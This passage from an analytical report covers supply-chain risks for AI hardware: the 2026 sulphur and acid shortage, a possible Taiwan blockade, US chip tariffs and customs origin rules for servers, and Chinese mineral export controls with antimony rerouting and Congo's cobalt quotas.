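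China made the shortage worse by restricting acid exports from 1 May to protect its farmers, who need acid for fertiliser. It normally exports about 5 million tonnes a year. Acid costs in Chile rose 44% in a month. Russia, Turkey and Zambia also announced or imposed limits on sulphur or acid. For Congo, Zambia's limits matter most because Zambia is next door and has smelters that produce acid.

Copper mines can afford expensive acid more easily than nickel plants. Laing and Roychoudhury put the added cost at $100–150 per tonne of refined copper, or about 1% of the metal's price. Several Congolese producers used less acid to make their stocks last longer, which probably meant recovering less copper from the same ore. None of these reports gives a total for the copper lost.

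### Early warnings and later results

Analysts warned of a shortage within days. On 4 March Argus Media's *Sulphur chokepoint threatens battery metals* (2026) named copper, cobalt, nickel and lithium as exposed and correctly identified how the shortage would spread. CRU, another consultancy, told CNA that consumption would have to slow if ships were held up for more than two weeks. Benchmark later calculated that more than half of the lithium, cobalt and rare-earth production expected in 2026 was "exposed".

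Exposure to the shortage did not necessarily mean lost output, because buyers found Canadian sulphur, ran down stocks, paid more and used less. *Mining sector not as badly affected by Middle East conflict* (Nkomfe, 2026) reports that by August the consultancy Wood Mackenzie judged that the damage to metals and mining had been contained. Its clearest example was aluminium, where market participants had feared a shortfall of 2 to 3 million tonnes at the height of the conflict.

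CBS News reported a serious helium shortage two months later, which doesn't conflict with Wood Mackenzie's finding about metals. Many countries produce metals and traders can store them for years, while helium comes from a handful of countries and is hard to store. Metals buyers could also restock during a three-week truce, but Qatar had barely begun to restart its gas plants when the truce ended.

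The early warnings were mostly right about which industries would suffer but too pessimistic about how much they would produce. Forecasters assumed the strait was fully closed when it was only nearly closed, and they underestimated how much buyers would adapt. They also could not have known in March that there would be a truce. Without the sulphur that probably left the Gulf during those three weeks, Indonesia's cuts could have been much deeper.

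### What would stop in a Taiwan crisis

Closing the Taiwan Strait to passing ships would cause modest disruption, because they could sail east of the island instead, usually adding less than a day to the trip. Cutting off Taiwan itself would be more serious. It would block exports from the world's main source of advanced chips, much as closing Hormuz blocked Qatar's gas exports.

China could do this in two main ways. In a quarantine, its coast guard would inspect or turn back some ships and call it law enforcement. In a blockade, its armed forces would try to close the island's ports and airspace. Chips leave by air, so a quarantine limited to ships might barely affect chip exports at first.

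The United States imported about $19 billion worth of servers a month from Taiwan and Mexico in early 2026, and nearly all the AI servers among them depended on Taiwanese chips. Shipped as filled racks, they would fit on two or three 747 freighters a day. So few flights could keep a large part of the trade going only if airlines and insurers were willing to take the risk.

Fuel can't arrive that way, and Taiwan imports almost all of its energy. It generates close to half of its electricity from natural gas. In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, published *Lights Out?*, a set of 26 war games about a blockade. *Lights Out?* estimated that without new deliveries Taiwan's gas would last about 10 days, its coal 7 weeks and its oil 20 weeks.

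Taiwan would still have some electricity on day 11. TSMC uses roughly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, so the government could keep the company's factories running for a while by cutting off homes and other industries. The factories would also need chemicals and gases from abroad. Liquid helium would become a problem after about 45 days, unless they had large stocks of helium gas or recycled most of the helium they used.

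If a power failure ruined the unfinished wafers, TSMC would have to start again, and it usually takes 16 weeks to go from logic die to finished chip. A month without power could therefore mean around five months with few new chips. Dies that were already finished would reduce the shortfall if the packaging plants could still run.

Customers have few alternatives. Server makers outside Taiwan could use the chips they have in stock, but AI chips are scarce and most are installed right away. TSMC makes some advanced wafers in Arizona, and Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories, but none of them could take over most of Taiwan's output within a year. A chip designed for TSMC's process also needs months of redesign before another company can make it.

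Two widely cited studies estimate the cost of this, one published by Rhodium Group, an American research firm, in 2022 and the other by Bloomberg Economics in 2024.

| Study | Scenario | Main assumptions | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group, 2022 | Blockade | Taiwan's trade stops; leaves out sanctions and wider knock-on effects | More than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk |
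| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | Blockade | Taiwan loses its trade with the world for a year | About 5% of world output in the first year |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | War | Fighting also cuts trade between China and the West | About $10 trillion, or 10% of world output |

These figures measure different things. Rhodium's is the value of activity that a blockade would put at risk, including business that companies might save by using stockpiles or changing suppliers. Bloomberg's come from an economic model and depend heavily on how long Taiwan stays cut off and how other governments respond. Both studies predate most of the AI boom, so a new estimate would have to include far more spending on data centres that need Taiwanese chips.

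The Hormuz disruption suggests some caution about the largest estimates, because a blockade may leak, as that one did, and companies find workarounds that forecasters miss. But nickel plants and chip factories kept running in 2026 mostly on supplies from elsewhere, such as sulphur from Canada and helium from the United States. No other country has comparable capacity to make the most advanced chips.

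## Tariffs, origin rules and inspection at import

Importers paid little or no duty on most AI servers that entered the United States in 2026, but they still had to declare what the goods were, what they were worth and where they came from. A mistake in any of the three can lead to a tax bill, a penalty or a hold on the shipment.

### An import entry, step by step

A server assembled in Mexico may contain Taiwanese processors, South Korean memory and Chinese power supplies. A customs broker files its import entry with US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), usually before the truck carrying it reaches the border.

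The broker first assigns the server a tariff code. Most servers fall under 8471.50, computer boards and other parts under 8473.30, and bare chips under 8542. The chip tariff that began in January 2026 covers 8471.50 and 8473.30 but not 8542, according to CBP's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026). An importer can therefore owe the 25% tariff on a processor mounted on a board but not on the same processor shipped loose.

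The declared value is normally the price the importer paid, plus the value of any parts the importer supplied free of charge. If a cloud company buys $3 million of processors, sends them to an assembler, and is billed $1 million for the finished rack, the correct value is $4 million. A broker who copies the invoice will understate the value by three-quarters.

The entry lists one country of origin for the whole server, even if its parts came from several. The broker then calculates the duty. The ordinary US rate on servers is zero, so the broker mainly has to work out which extra tariffs and exemptions apply, each of which has its own code.

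CBP's software scores each shipment's risk based on the manifest, the entry and the companies' past record. A vague description such as "computer parts" or an unfamiliar importer can raise the score. Officers release most shipments without inspecting them, ask for more documents on some, and X-ray or open a few. If they open a crated rack, the buyer may want to test it again before accepting it.

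After CBP releases a shipment, the importer generally has ten working days to pay the duty, and CBP usually has about a year to revise the amount. A wrong claim may therefore be discovered long after the server is running.

### Which country a server comes from

Processing abroad gives a product a new origin if it causes a substantial transformation, meaning it produces a new article with a different name, character or use. The wording comes from a 1908 Supreme Court case about imported bottle corks.

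Mounting hundreds of components on a bare circuit board usually passes the substantial transformation test, but fitting finished boards, drives and power supplies into a case may not. In *Energizer Battery v. United States* (2016), the Court of International Trade ruled that assembling a flashlight in Vermont from about 50 mostly Chinese components did not give it a new origin, because the parts already had a fixed purpose. A Mexican factory that bolts finished Taiwanese servers into a rack could face the same objection. The test has no percentage threshold, but an importer who is unsure of the result can ask CBP for a binding ruling in advance.

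The US-Mexico-Canada trade agreement (USMCA) has separate origin rules, based on changes of tariff code or the share of value added in North America. A rack can pass these and still count as Taiwanese under the older test. The difference affects whether a rack owes the duties the United States imposed in July 2026, because CBP's *Section 301 Forced Labor Import Duties* (2026) limits the Mexican exemption to goods that are both "products of Mexico" and duty-free under the agreement.

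Whether the server needs an export licence depends on the performance of its chips, the American technology behind them, the destination and the user, not on either test. A server that is Mexican for customs purposes may still need a US licence for re-export.

### The chip tariff

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act lets the president tax imports that threaten national security. President Trump used it to impose a 25% tariff from 15 January 2026 on a very narrow group of products, as set out in the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The product must have one of three tariff codes and contain a chip that falls in one of two bands:

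- total processing performance (TPP) of 14,000 to 17,500 and memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second
- TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 and memory bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes per second

TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. That TPP and its memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second put it in the first band. AMD's MI325X falls in the second.

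Outlook Business' *US Semiconductor Policy* reports that the tariff's main target was chips shipped from Taiwan to the United States for testing and then on to China. Customs normally refunds duty on re-exported goods, but the proclamation rules out refunds for this tariff. WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that Nvidia said in November it had stopped shipping H200s to China, which means much of that traffic has ended.

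Seven kinds of use are exempt, including research, repairs, start-ups, the public sector and data centres. The data-centre exemption covers only facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, which is roughly what 700 racks draw at 140 kilowatts each. Smaller operators have to qualify under another exemption. A distributor that doesn't yet know its final customer can't safely claim any of them.

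Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, credits the data-centre exemption with letting in $143.2 billion of computer processing units almost free of the tariff in the first half of the year. The tariff's narrow memory-bandwidth bands probably explain more of this than the exemption does. The chips in a GB300 rack have a memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second, above both bands, so no tariff is due on the rack even if it goes to a small data centre.

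A broader tariff could change that. The Commerce Department's review of data-centre chips was due to the president by 1 July but had not appeared by 27 August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). In September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that companies producing in the United States would pay no chip duties and others should expect them, according to *Lutnick* (The Korea Times, 2026). UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*, a Taiwanese press report, says Washington had still not published the broader rate in late November. Taiwan has negotiated a zero rate within a quota and at most 15% beyond it.

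Ending the data-centre exemption alone would raise little money. A 25% tariff on all the imports Hsiao counts would cost importers about $36 billion every six months. Moving assembly to Mexico wouldn't avoid the tariff under its present terms, because CBP also collects it on goods covered by trade agreements.

### Other duties in force, proposed and ended

| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | Main effect |
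|---|---|---|
| Section 232 chip tariff | In force since 15 January | 25% on products with H200-class or MI325X-class chips, unless exempt |
| Section 301 forced-labour duties | In force since 24 July | 10–12.5% on goods from 60 economies, with many exemptions |
| Older Section 301 duties on China | In force | Extra duty on Chinese chips and some critical minerals |
| Section 232 polysilicon measures | Due to start on 4 December | Minimum prices, and 15% on wafers and ingots |
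| Section 301 excess-capacity tariffs | Proposed on 25 November | Up to 15–35% on goods from 14 economies, with servers mostly exempt |
| Emergency-powers tariffs, including the transshipment penalty | Struck down in February | None |
| Section 122 global tariff | Expired on 24 July | None |

Section 301 of the Trade Act allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. In July the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) used it against economies that had failed to ban imports made with forced labour (USTR, 2026). Goods from Taiwan face a combined rate of 10%, including any ordinary duty, while goods from China, Thailand and Vietnam face an extra 12.5%.

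Servers are probably exempt from these duties. Mondaq's *New Forced Labor Tariffs Imposed On 60 U.S. Trading Partners* (2026) reports that USTR kept nearly all the exemptions from the global tariff that the new duties replaced, and those exemptions included certain electronics. An importer still has to check the exact tariff code. The duties also face two lawsuits that importers filed on the day the duties began, according to Akerman (2026).

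The excess-capacity proposal would raise Taiwan's general rate to as much as 15% and Vietnam's to 35%, according to Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026). Servers, chips and PCs would be exempt, but technology from China would face a tariff of up to 10%, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*. Kelley Drye's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026) says the new tariffs on China would be added to the older Section 301 duties. USTR made no finding on Mexico. It must announce its final action by 11 March 2027, and Sheppard's *Capacity For More Tariffs?* (2026) found no effective date as of 4 December.

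For many goods, the new tariff would only top up the July duty. If no exemption applied, the importer of a $32,000 cooling unit from Taiwan would owe $3,200 now and a total of $4,800 under the proposal. The extra $1,600 is less than the loss from leaving a rack idle for five hours. But Crowell & Moring point out that the notices contain no formula for subtracting existing duties, so importers can't yet be sure what they would owe.

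#### The transshipment penalty

In July 2025 President Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to order a 40% duty on goods that CBP found had passed through a third country to avoid a higher tariff. The Supreme Court struck down the tariffs based on that law in *Learning Resources v. Trump* in February 2026, according to Hunton's *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026). The 40% duty lost its legal basis as a result. A temporary 10% tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act ran from 24 February to 24 July, according to Mondaq's *Global Tariffs, Repackaged* (2026).

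A false statement of origin is still illegal under ordinary customs law. The penalty for a careless one can reach twice the unpaid duty, or 20% of the goods' value if no duty was lost. Carelessly misstating the origin of a duty-free $4 million rack could therefore bring a penalty of $800,000. USTR also remains concerned about rerouting. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) reports that the finding on Vietnam, which faces the highest proposed rate, cites a failure to address transshipment.

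#### Minerals

The January decision on critical minerals ordered negotiations and imposed no tariffs, according to Mondaq's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*. USTR also exempted raw materials from the July duties where a tariff could cause a domestic shortage. Several Chinese minerals, however, are subject to the older Section 301 duties, which were extended to tungsten, wafers and polysilicon, according to CBP guidance. The tariff on primary aluminium is generally 50% regardless of country of origin, according to National Law Review's *Section 232 Aluminum Program Ties Reduced-Duty Import Allowances to U.S. Production Investments* (2026).

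The rules for polysilicon, the purified silicon used for wafers and solar cells, are more complicated. Hunton's *US Imposes New Tariffs and Minimum Import Prices on Polysilicon* (2026) gives minimum prices of $21 per kilogram for polysilicon and $100 for wafers. An importer must document that the first independent US sale will meet the minimum, or that an earlier contract fixed the price. On wafers declared at $60 per kilogram, an importer with these documents would owe the $40 shortfall plus 15% of $60, or $49, and an importer without them would owe $109. Wafers for advanced chips cost far more than the minimum, and those that go straight to TSMC in Taiwan do not pass through US customs.

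Duties on minor metals are small in absolute terms. A 25% duty on all the gallium metal the United States imported in 2025 would have cost less than $4 million.

### One server with and without the exemption

Suppose a Taiwanese company ships a server with eight H200 chips, worth $300,000, to an American buyer. If the server is going to a 200-megawatt AI data centre, the broker enters the exemption code 9903.79.03 and the duty is zero. If it is going to a 20-megawatt site and no other exemption applies, the buyer owes $75,000 in duty.

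In a week's hold, the owner would lose 1,344 hours of chip rental (8 chips × 24 hours × 7 days). At an assumed $4 an hour per chip, between the rates for the older A100 and the newer B300, that is about $5,400.

| Shipment | Duty | Cost of a week's hold |
|---|---|---|
| H200 server, exempt | $0 | $5,400 |
| H200 server, not exempt | $75,000 | $5,400 |
| GB300 rack, current rules | $0 | $58,000–88,000 |
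| GB300 rack, if a 25% tariff covered it | $1,000,000 | $58,000–88,000 |

Under current rules, a hold at import is a larger risk than a tariff for most racks. A 25% tariff would cost the same as a delay of 80 to 120 days, but it probably wouldn't stop the purchase, because it would add about $770 a day to the interest and write-off on a rack that earns $8,700 a day at reserved prices.

### Hold times and trusted traders

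CBP publishes no regular figures on how long it holds servers. Once goods arrive for examination, it has five working days by law to release or detain them. If it detains them and makes no decision within 30 days, the law generally treats the goods as refused entry, which the importer can challenge. An examination can also delay other companies' goods if a forwarder has combined them in the same shipment.

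CBP can detain imports even when the importer has paid the duty. In June 2026 it ordered its officers to detain copper products made in Serbia because of evidence of forced labour, according to USTR (2026). The importer then has to disprove the allegation or send the copper elsewhere.

Companies can try to reduce inspections by joining a trusted-trader scheme. In the American scheme, the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism, members let CBP review their security in return for fewer examinations and priority when one is needed. Members can also use special truck lanes at the Mexican border if the carrier and driver have enrolled. Many other countries run similar schemes, and some recognise each other's members.

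The evidence that membership saves time is weak. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that members' shipments did not consistently have fewer examinations, fewer holds or shorter processing times. CBP then found errors in the data, so the audit did not settle whether members receive these benefits.

Even a modest benefit could be worthwhile for a large importer. If 2% of racks faced a week-long examination, the expected loss would be about $1,200 to $1,800 per rack. Halving that risk would save roughly $190,000 to $280,000 on a 320-rack project, but only a few thousand dollars a year for a company that imports five racks annually.

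## Mineral export licences and rerouting through third countries

A tariff raises the price of an imported mineral, but a missing export licence can stop the sale. China requires licences to export gallium, germanium, antimony and some rare earths to any country. In December 2024 it also banned shipments of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It has since suspended that ban, but hardly any Chinese antimony has returned to the American market.

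### How a Chinese licence works

The seller in China applies for the licence. The *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024), issued by China's cabinet, the State Council, sets out the procedure for dual-use items, which are goods, technologies and services with both civilian and military uses. The seller sends the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) the sales contract, a technical description or test report, and documents showing who will use the material and for what. MOFCOM can also ask for a certificate from the government of the buyer's country. The end user must promise not to change the use or pass the material on without MOFCOM's permission.

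A single-item licence covers one export to one end user and lasts up to a year. A general licence covers repeated exports for up to three years, but only exporters with an internal compliance system and regular customers can apply. Customs officers won't release a controlled cargo without a licence. If they suspect a seller has misdescribed a cargo, they can hold it while MOFCOM decides what it is.

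MOFCOM has 45 working days to decide on a licence application, which is nine weeks if there are no holidays, about as long as American gallium users' average stock would last. The 45 days start only when MOFCOM accepts the application, and they exclude time spent on expert advice or on inspecting the exporter or end user. Cases that need the State Council's approval and sales to buyers on MOFCOM's watchlist have no time limit. Canada's Trade Commissioner Service, in *Understanding China's Export Control Law*, warns that MOFCOM often exceeds its published times.

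Officials can therefore slow exports without refusing them. In January 2026 China banned dual-use exports to Japan's military, and MOFCOM said civilian users would not be affected. Reuters' *China Curbs Rare Earth Exports to Japanese Companies after Dual-Use Ban* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had stopped reviewing licence applications across all of Japanese industry, which Reuters could not confirm. Later trade figures fit the Journal's account for at least yttrium. Japan received 4,000 kg of Chinese yttrium oxide in September 2026, down from 51,000 kg a year earlier, according to UA.News' *China extends pause on rare-earth export restrictions*.

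#### The claim over later re-exports

China also claims authority over its minerals after they leave the country. The regulation lets MOFCOM apply the rules to people abroad who transfer Chinese dual-use items, or foreign-made items that contain them. MOFCOM has little direct power over a trader in Thailand, but it can forbid Chinese companies from supplying that trader. Chinese authorities can also prosecute a seller in China who didn't do enough to find out where the goods would end up.

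Rules announced in October 2025 would have extended this claim much further. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would have required foreign companies to get a Chinese permit to export certain magnets, or parts containing them, if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the item's value. A $50 fan motor would have reached that threshold with five cents' worth of dysprosium. MOFCOM would also have reviewed, case by case, exports for making chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, including TSMC's AI chips. China suspended the rules in November 2025, before the 0.1% threshold took effect.

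### From licences to a ban, and the present pauses

China began licensing gallium and germanium exports on 1 August 2023, ten months after the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. China's commerce ministry did not name a target country, but *China's mineral export restrictions* (Wachtmeister, 2025), a study for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, found that direct exports of both metals to the United States and the Netherlands stopped immediately and had not resumed by late 2025. The Netherlands had been the largest buyer of China's raw gallium, and its government had joined the American chip restrictions in March 2023.

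China extended its export licensing to antimony in September 2024. On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip rules again, MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States "in principle". Direct shipments of gallium and germanium had already been at zero for 16 months, so the ban changed little for them, but the notice added a threat of legal action against anyone, in any country, who passed these Chinese minerals on to an American buyer. It also prohibited all dual-use exports to US military users or for military purposes.

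In April 2025 China responded to new American tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. China issued further rules in October. Presidents Xi and Trump then agreed a truce in South Korea, and China suspended some of its measures for a year.

| Chinese measure | Began | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
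| Licences for antimony | September 2024 | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users or for military use | December 2024 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths and related magnets | April 2025 | In force |
| Wider rare-earth controls | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

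China extended both suspensions in November 2026, but only by two months. *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (Reuters, 2026) reports that one now ends on 10 January, and Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reports that the other ends on 27 January. The tariff truce also ends on 10 January (VOA, 2026). Neither suspension is certain to last, because MOFCOM has threatened countermeasures over new American limits on Chinese companies' use of AI chips in overseas data centres (The Straits Times).

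China has also added restrictions during the truce. In June 2026 it put ten American entities on its control list, including the rare-earth miners MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, according to *Recent China Export Control Actions Signal Active Enforcement for Rare Earths* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Nobody in any country may now send them Chinese dual-use items.

Other changes have made exports easier. MOFCOM began issuing general licences for rare earths in December 2025, although only large Chinese producers could get them, according to Asia Financial's *China Says It'll Approve Rare Earth Licences For 'Civilian Use'*. The Brazilian press report *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (Exame, 2026) notes that the White House had said the truce would also bring general licences for gallium, germanium and antimony.

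### China's reasons and its critics

MOFCOM says it controls these minerals to protect national security and meet international obligations such as preventing the spread of weapons. It denies targeting any particular country. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, told Global Times that clear controls also help companies anticipate changes in supply.

Antimony is used in ammunition, and the United States cites similar security grounds for restricting chips. China also kept its ban on exports to military users throughout the truce, which fits a security motive. But security alone can't explain why China announced its ban on exports to the United States one day after new US chip rules, or why it suspended that ban as part of a tariff deal.

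Wachtmeister concludes that China mainly wanted to deter further American restrictions. He also suggests that China wants to keep more processing at home, and the gallium figures support this. After licensing began, average exports of raw gallium fell by 66%, while those of processed gallium fell by only 4%. The Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) argues that the controls give China powerful leverage now but could weaken that leverage later, because they push other countries to pay for new mines and refineries.

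### What licensing did to volumes and prices

Wachtmeister compared average monthly exports before and after each control, using Chinese customs data up to October 2025. He left out the first three to six months, when exporters were waiting for their first licences.

| Product | Change in average monthly exports | Peak rise in European price |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gallium | −66% | 365% |
| Germanium metal | −60% | 400% |
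| Antimony | −80% (oxide), −94% (metal) | 437% |
| Dysprosium oxide | −29% | 289% |
| Yttrium oxide | −50% | – |
| Rare-earth magnets | +25% | – |

The price column shows the peak after each control began, not the average. The antimony figure also overstates the effect of licensing, because it starts from January 2023 and prices were rising well before China announced the licences. Crux Investor, an investment site, puts the Western price at $9.80 a pound in August 2024, the month of the announcement, and $27.50 at its peak in June 2025, a rise of about 180%. By June 2026 the price had fallen to $14.50, which Crux Investor attributes mainly to lower demand and new supply.

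Chinese gallium producers gained little from the higher prices abroad. The average value per kilogram of their raw gallium exports fell by 19%, according to Wachtmeister, while the European price more than quadrupled. Most of the difference presumably went to traders who already held metal outside China. Buyers in China paid much less than buyers in Europe, and that gap lasted into 2026.

The best-documented factory stoppages involved magnets. Magnet exports rose on average in Wachtmeister's table, but he excludes the months when the stoppages happened. China exported 1,239 tonnes of magnets in May 2025, 74% less than a year earlier, according to *Rare earth supply bottlenecks set to persist in 2026* (Keen and Georges, 2026). Some European and American carmakers paused production lines. By December, monthly exports had recovered to 5,952 tonnes.

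Magnets outside China cost around 30% more than Chinese ones in July 2025, a much smaller gap than for gallium. Price rises are therefore a poor predictor of which factories will stop production.

Rare-earth trade hasn't returned to normal. The United States received 512 tonnes of Chinese magnets in August 2026, 13% less than a year before, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). The volume of China's exports of rare-earth ores, metals and compounds fell 6.4% in the first half of 2026, but their value rose 61.1%, according to ANI's *China's rare earth export value jumps 61.1% YoY* (2026). The average price rose about 72%, from $5.87 to $10.11 per kilogram, though a change in the product mix may explain part of the increase.

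Yttrium is an extreme case. It costs about $1.15 million a tonne in Europe, roughly 125 times the $9,144 it costs in China, according to an estimate by the price-reporting company Argus cited by UA.News. The suspension did not help yttrium buyers, because the April 2025 licensing rules still apply to yttrium.

### How antimony reached the United States

The United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, roughly as much as in the previous three years combined. BNN Bloomberg's *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China's export ban* (2025), a Reuters investigation, found that both countries had become top-three destinations for Chinese antimony, though neither had been in the top ten in 2023.

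Neither country mines much antimony. Each has a single smelter, and Mexico's reopened only in April 2025. Two executives at American companies told Reuters that they had recently obtained restricted minerals from China.

Shipping records show that Thai Unipet Industries, a subsidiary of the Chinese producer Youngsun Chemicals, shipped at least 3,366 tonnes of antimony products to the United States between December and May, about 27 times as much as a year earlier. The buyer was a Texas company, Youngsun & Essen, which had bought most of its antimony trioxide from Youngsun Chemicals before the ban. Reuters could not reach Unipet, and the other two companies did not answer its questions.

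American law doesn't forbid any of this. The risk falls on the people who get the material out of China, as in a separate gallium trade that Levi Parker, who runs the American company Gallant Metals, described to Reuters. He said he obtained about 200 kg of gallium a month from China. Over a year, that would equal about a tenth of American gallium imports. Agents bought the gallium from producers, and a shipping company sent it through another Asian country in packages labelled as iron, zinc or art supplies. Parker wanted 500 kg a month, but larger shipments were more likely to attract attention.

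### Checking a country's exports against its own supply

Analysts can look for rerouting by asking whether a country could have produced what it exported. With every quantity in tonnes of antimony, the calculation is:

U = X + D − M − I − S

- U is the amount that neither local mines, stocks nor other suppliers can explain.
- X is the country's exports.
- D is what its own factories use.
- M is its mine output.
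- I is its imports from countries other than China.
- S is the amount it takes out of stock.

Antimony oxide is about 83.5% antimony by weight, so the 3,834 tonnes contained roughly 3,200 tonnes of the metal. Thailand and Mexico mine almost no antimony, so to export that much without Chinese material, they would have needed to get it from other suppliers or from stock. A simultaneous jump in Chinese shipments to both countries and the limited smelting capacity make China the more likely source.

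This still doesn't prove that any particular cargo was Chinese. A bill of lading lists the goods, the parties and the ports, but not necessarily where the raw material came from. Reuters notes that Unipet's records contain no specific evidence of transshipment.

The calculation can't show whether a sale broke the rules either. A Thai plant that turns Chinese antimony metal into oxide makes a different product, which US customs may treat as Thai. MOFCOM could still claim authority over the oxide because it contains Chinese metal. Trade statistics record both steps but not which legal view would prevail.

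The recorded weights may be wrong. *America Recorded Five Times the Antimony Oxide Seven Suppliers Reported* (Perera, 2026) compares American import records with the exporters' own. Between December 2024 and May 2025, US customs recorded 12,454 tonnes of antimony oxide from Belgium, worth $78.7 million. Belgium recorded only 1,902 tonnes of exports to the United States, worth $79.7 million. The American weight implies a price of about $6 per kilogram, and the Belgian weight about $42.

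At the average metal price for 2025, the antimony in a kilogram of pure oxide was worth about $46. Belgium's weight therefore looks more plausible, although Perera, an independent analyst, does not rule out that the material was unusually cheap. If the American weights are too high, total US imports rose much less than they appeared to.

This problem does not seem to explain the Thai surge. Perera's seven suppliers reported a fifth of the weight that American customs did, and adding Thailand raises the share to about 29%. That increase implies that Thailand recorded exports to America of roughly 3,000 tonnes or slightly more, close to the total on Unipet's bills of lading.

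### The crackdown of 2025

China began a campaign against mineral smuggling in May 2025. Officials from MOFCOM, the police, customs and the Supreme People's Court met in Shenzhen and accused foreign entities of working with people in China to get around export controls, as Wong reports in *China targets smugglers to strengthen export controls on critical minerals*. China's main intelligence agency later said it had detected illegal transshipment.

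China exported 88% less antimony and 95% less germanium in June 2025 than in January, according to Malaya's *Chinese exports of 2 critical minerals plunge even as rare earths rebound* (2025). Antimony exports to Thailand had fallen by 90% from their April record, and China had sent none to Mexico since April. SMM's *China's antimony oxide exports continued to decline sharply on a MoM basis* (2025) puts China's worldwide exports of antimony trioxide that June at 87 tonnes.

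The timing suggests the crackdown caused much of the fall, and lawful buyers seem to have suffered too. Belgium, where the refiner Umicore makes germanium products, received no Chinese germanium after May 2025, according to Wachtmeister's customs data. Exporters who fear prosecution may refuse an unfamiliar customer even if the sale would be legal.

In December 2025 a Shenzhen court sentenced 27 people for smuggling more than 166 tonnes of antimony ingots, of which customs had seized 96. The main defendant received 12 years in prison and a fine of about $142,000 (Howe, 2025, *Chinese court sentences 27 people for smuggling antimony ingots*). The smuggled total was about half the 327 tonnes of ingots that China officially exported in the first ten months of that year.

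The possible profits explain why people took the risk. Caixin's *China Jails Critical Mineral Smugglers for Up to 12 years* (2025) gives prices that month of about $36,000 a tonne in Europe and $23,000 in China. At a difference of $13,000 a tonne, 166 tonnes would sell for almost $2.2 million more in Europe, before subtracting bribes, freight and losses from seizures.

Enforcement has continued during the truce. In May 2026, Chinese authorities detained two Japanese employees of a large company on suspicion of smuggling, reportedly over rare-earth items. The next month, a Chinese optics company disclosed that customs investigators had taken measures against its chairman over allegations that the company had declared germanium lenses as ordinary glass. On 1 July, MOFCOM began a scheme to encourage people to report violations. Morgan Lewis says Chinese suppliers now ask foreign buyers far more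 detailed questions about their customers and products.

### Whether rerouting defeats a ban

Reuters found in July 2025 that American imports of antimony, gallium and germanium were on course to match or exceed their levels before the ban. That supports the view that banning exports to one country doesn't work, at least for a few months. But American records may overstate antimony imports, and all three minerals cost much more than before.

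Later antimony imports reflect more than rerouting. Before licensing, about two-thirds of America's imported antimony oxide came from China. In the nine months after China suspended the ban, less than 3% did, according to Perera. Yet from December 2025 to August 2026, US imports averaged 1,517 tonnes a month, 87% of the level before licensing, mainly from Thailand, Belgium, France, South Korea and Bolivia.

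Chinese antimony exports were close to zero from May 2025 until at least October, when Wachtmeister's data end, so legal Chinese exports sent through third countries can't account for much of the American supply in that period. Smelters must have found other ore, used old stock or bought smuggled metal. The first explanation is consistent with Crux Investor's account of new supply, but trade data can't distinguish between the three.

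Buyers paid about $21 per kilogram for this oxide, compared with $8.60 before licensing. At 1,517 tonnes a month, they paid almost $19 million more each month, a small cost for the American economy. Chinese controls raised the price of antimony far more than they reduced the amount American buyers received, although some of the price increase came before the licences.

China's ban on military users is harder to judge. Once a trader has mixed or relabelled the metal, a Chinese supplier may be unable to tell whether it ends up in a flame retardant or in ammunition. Wachtmeister and the Carnegie Endowment both doubt that China can fully enforce its rules abroad. China's best chance is to catch the goods before they leave the country, as it did in most of its known cases.

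A buyer's chance of evading a ban also depends on how much material it needs. Someone can hide 200 kg of gallium in ordinary parcels. A carmaker that needs regular deliveries of magnets made to its own specifications has fewer ways to buy them under a false name.

### Congo's cobalt quotas

The Democratic Republic of Congo limits how much cobalt leaves the country but not who receives it. In October 2025 it replaced its first export ban with quotas. They allowed 18,125 tonnes for the rest of 2025 and 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027, according to Investing News Network's *DRC Reinstates Export Ban to Boost Cobalt Prices* (2026). Miners may sell 87,000 tonnes of the annual total, and the state keeps the rest as a reserve. The country mined about 230,000 tonnes in 2025.

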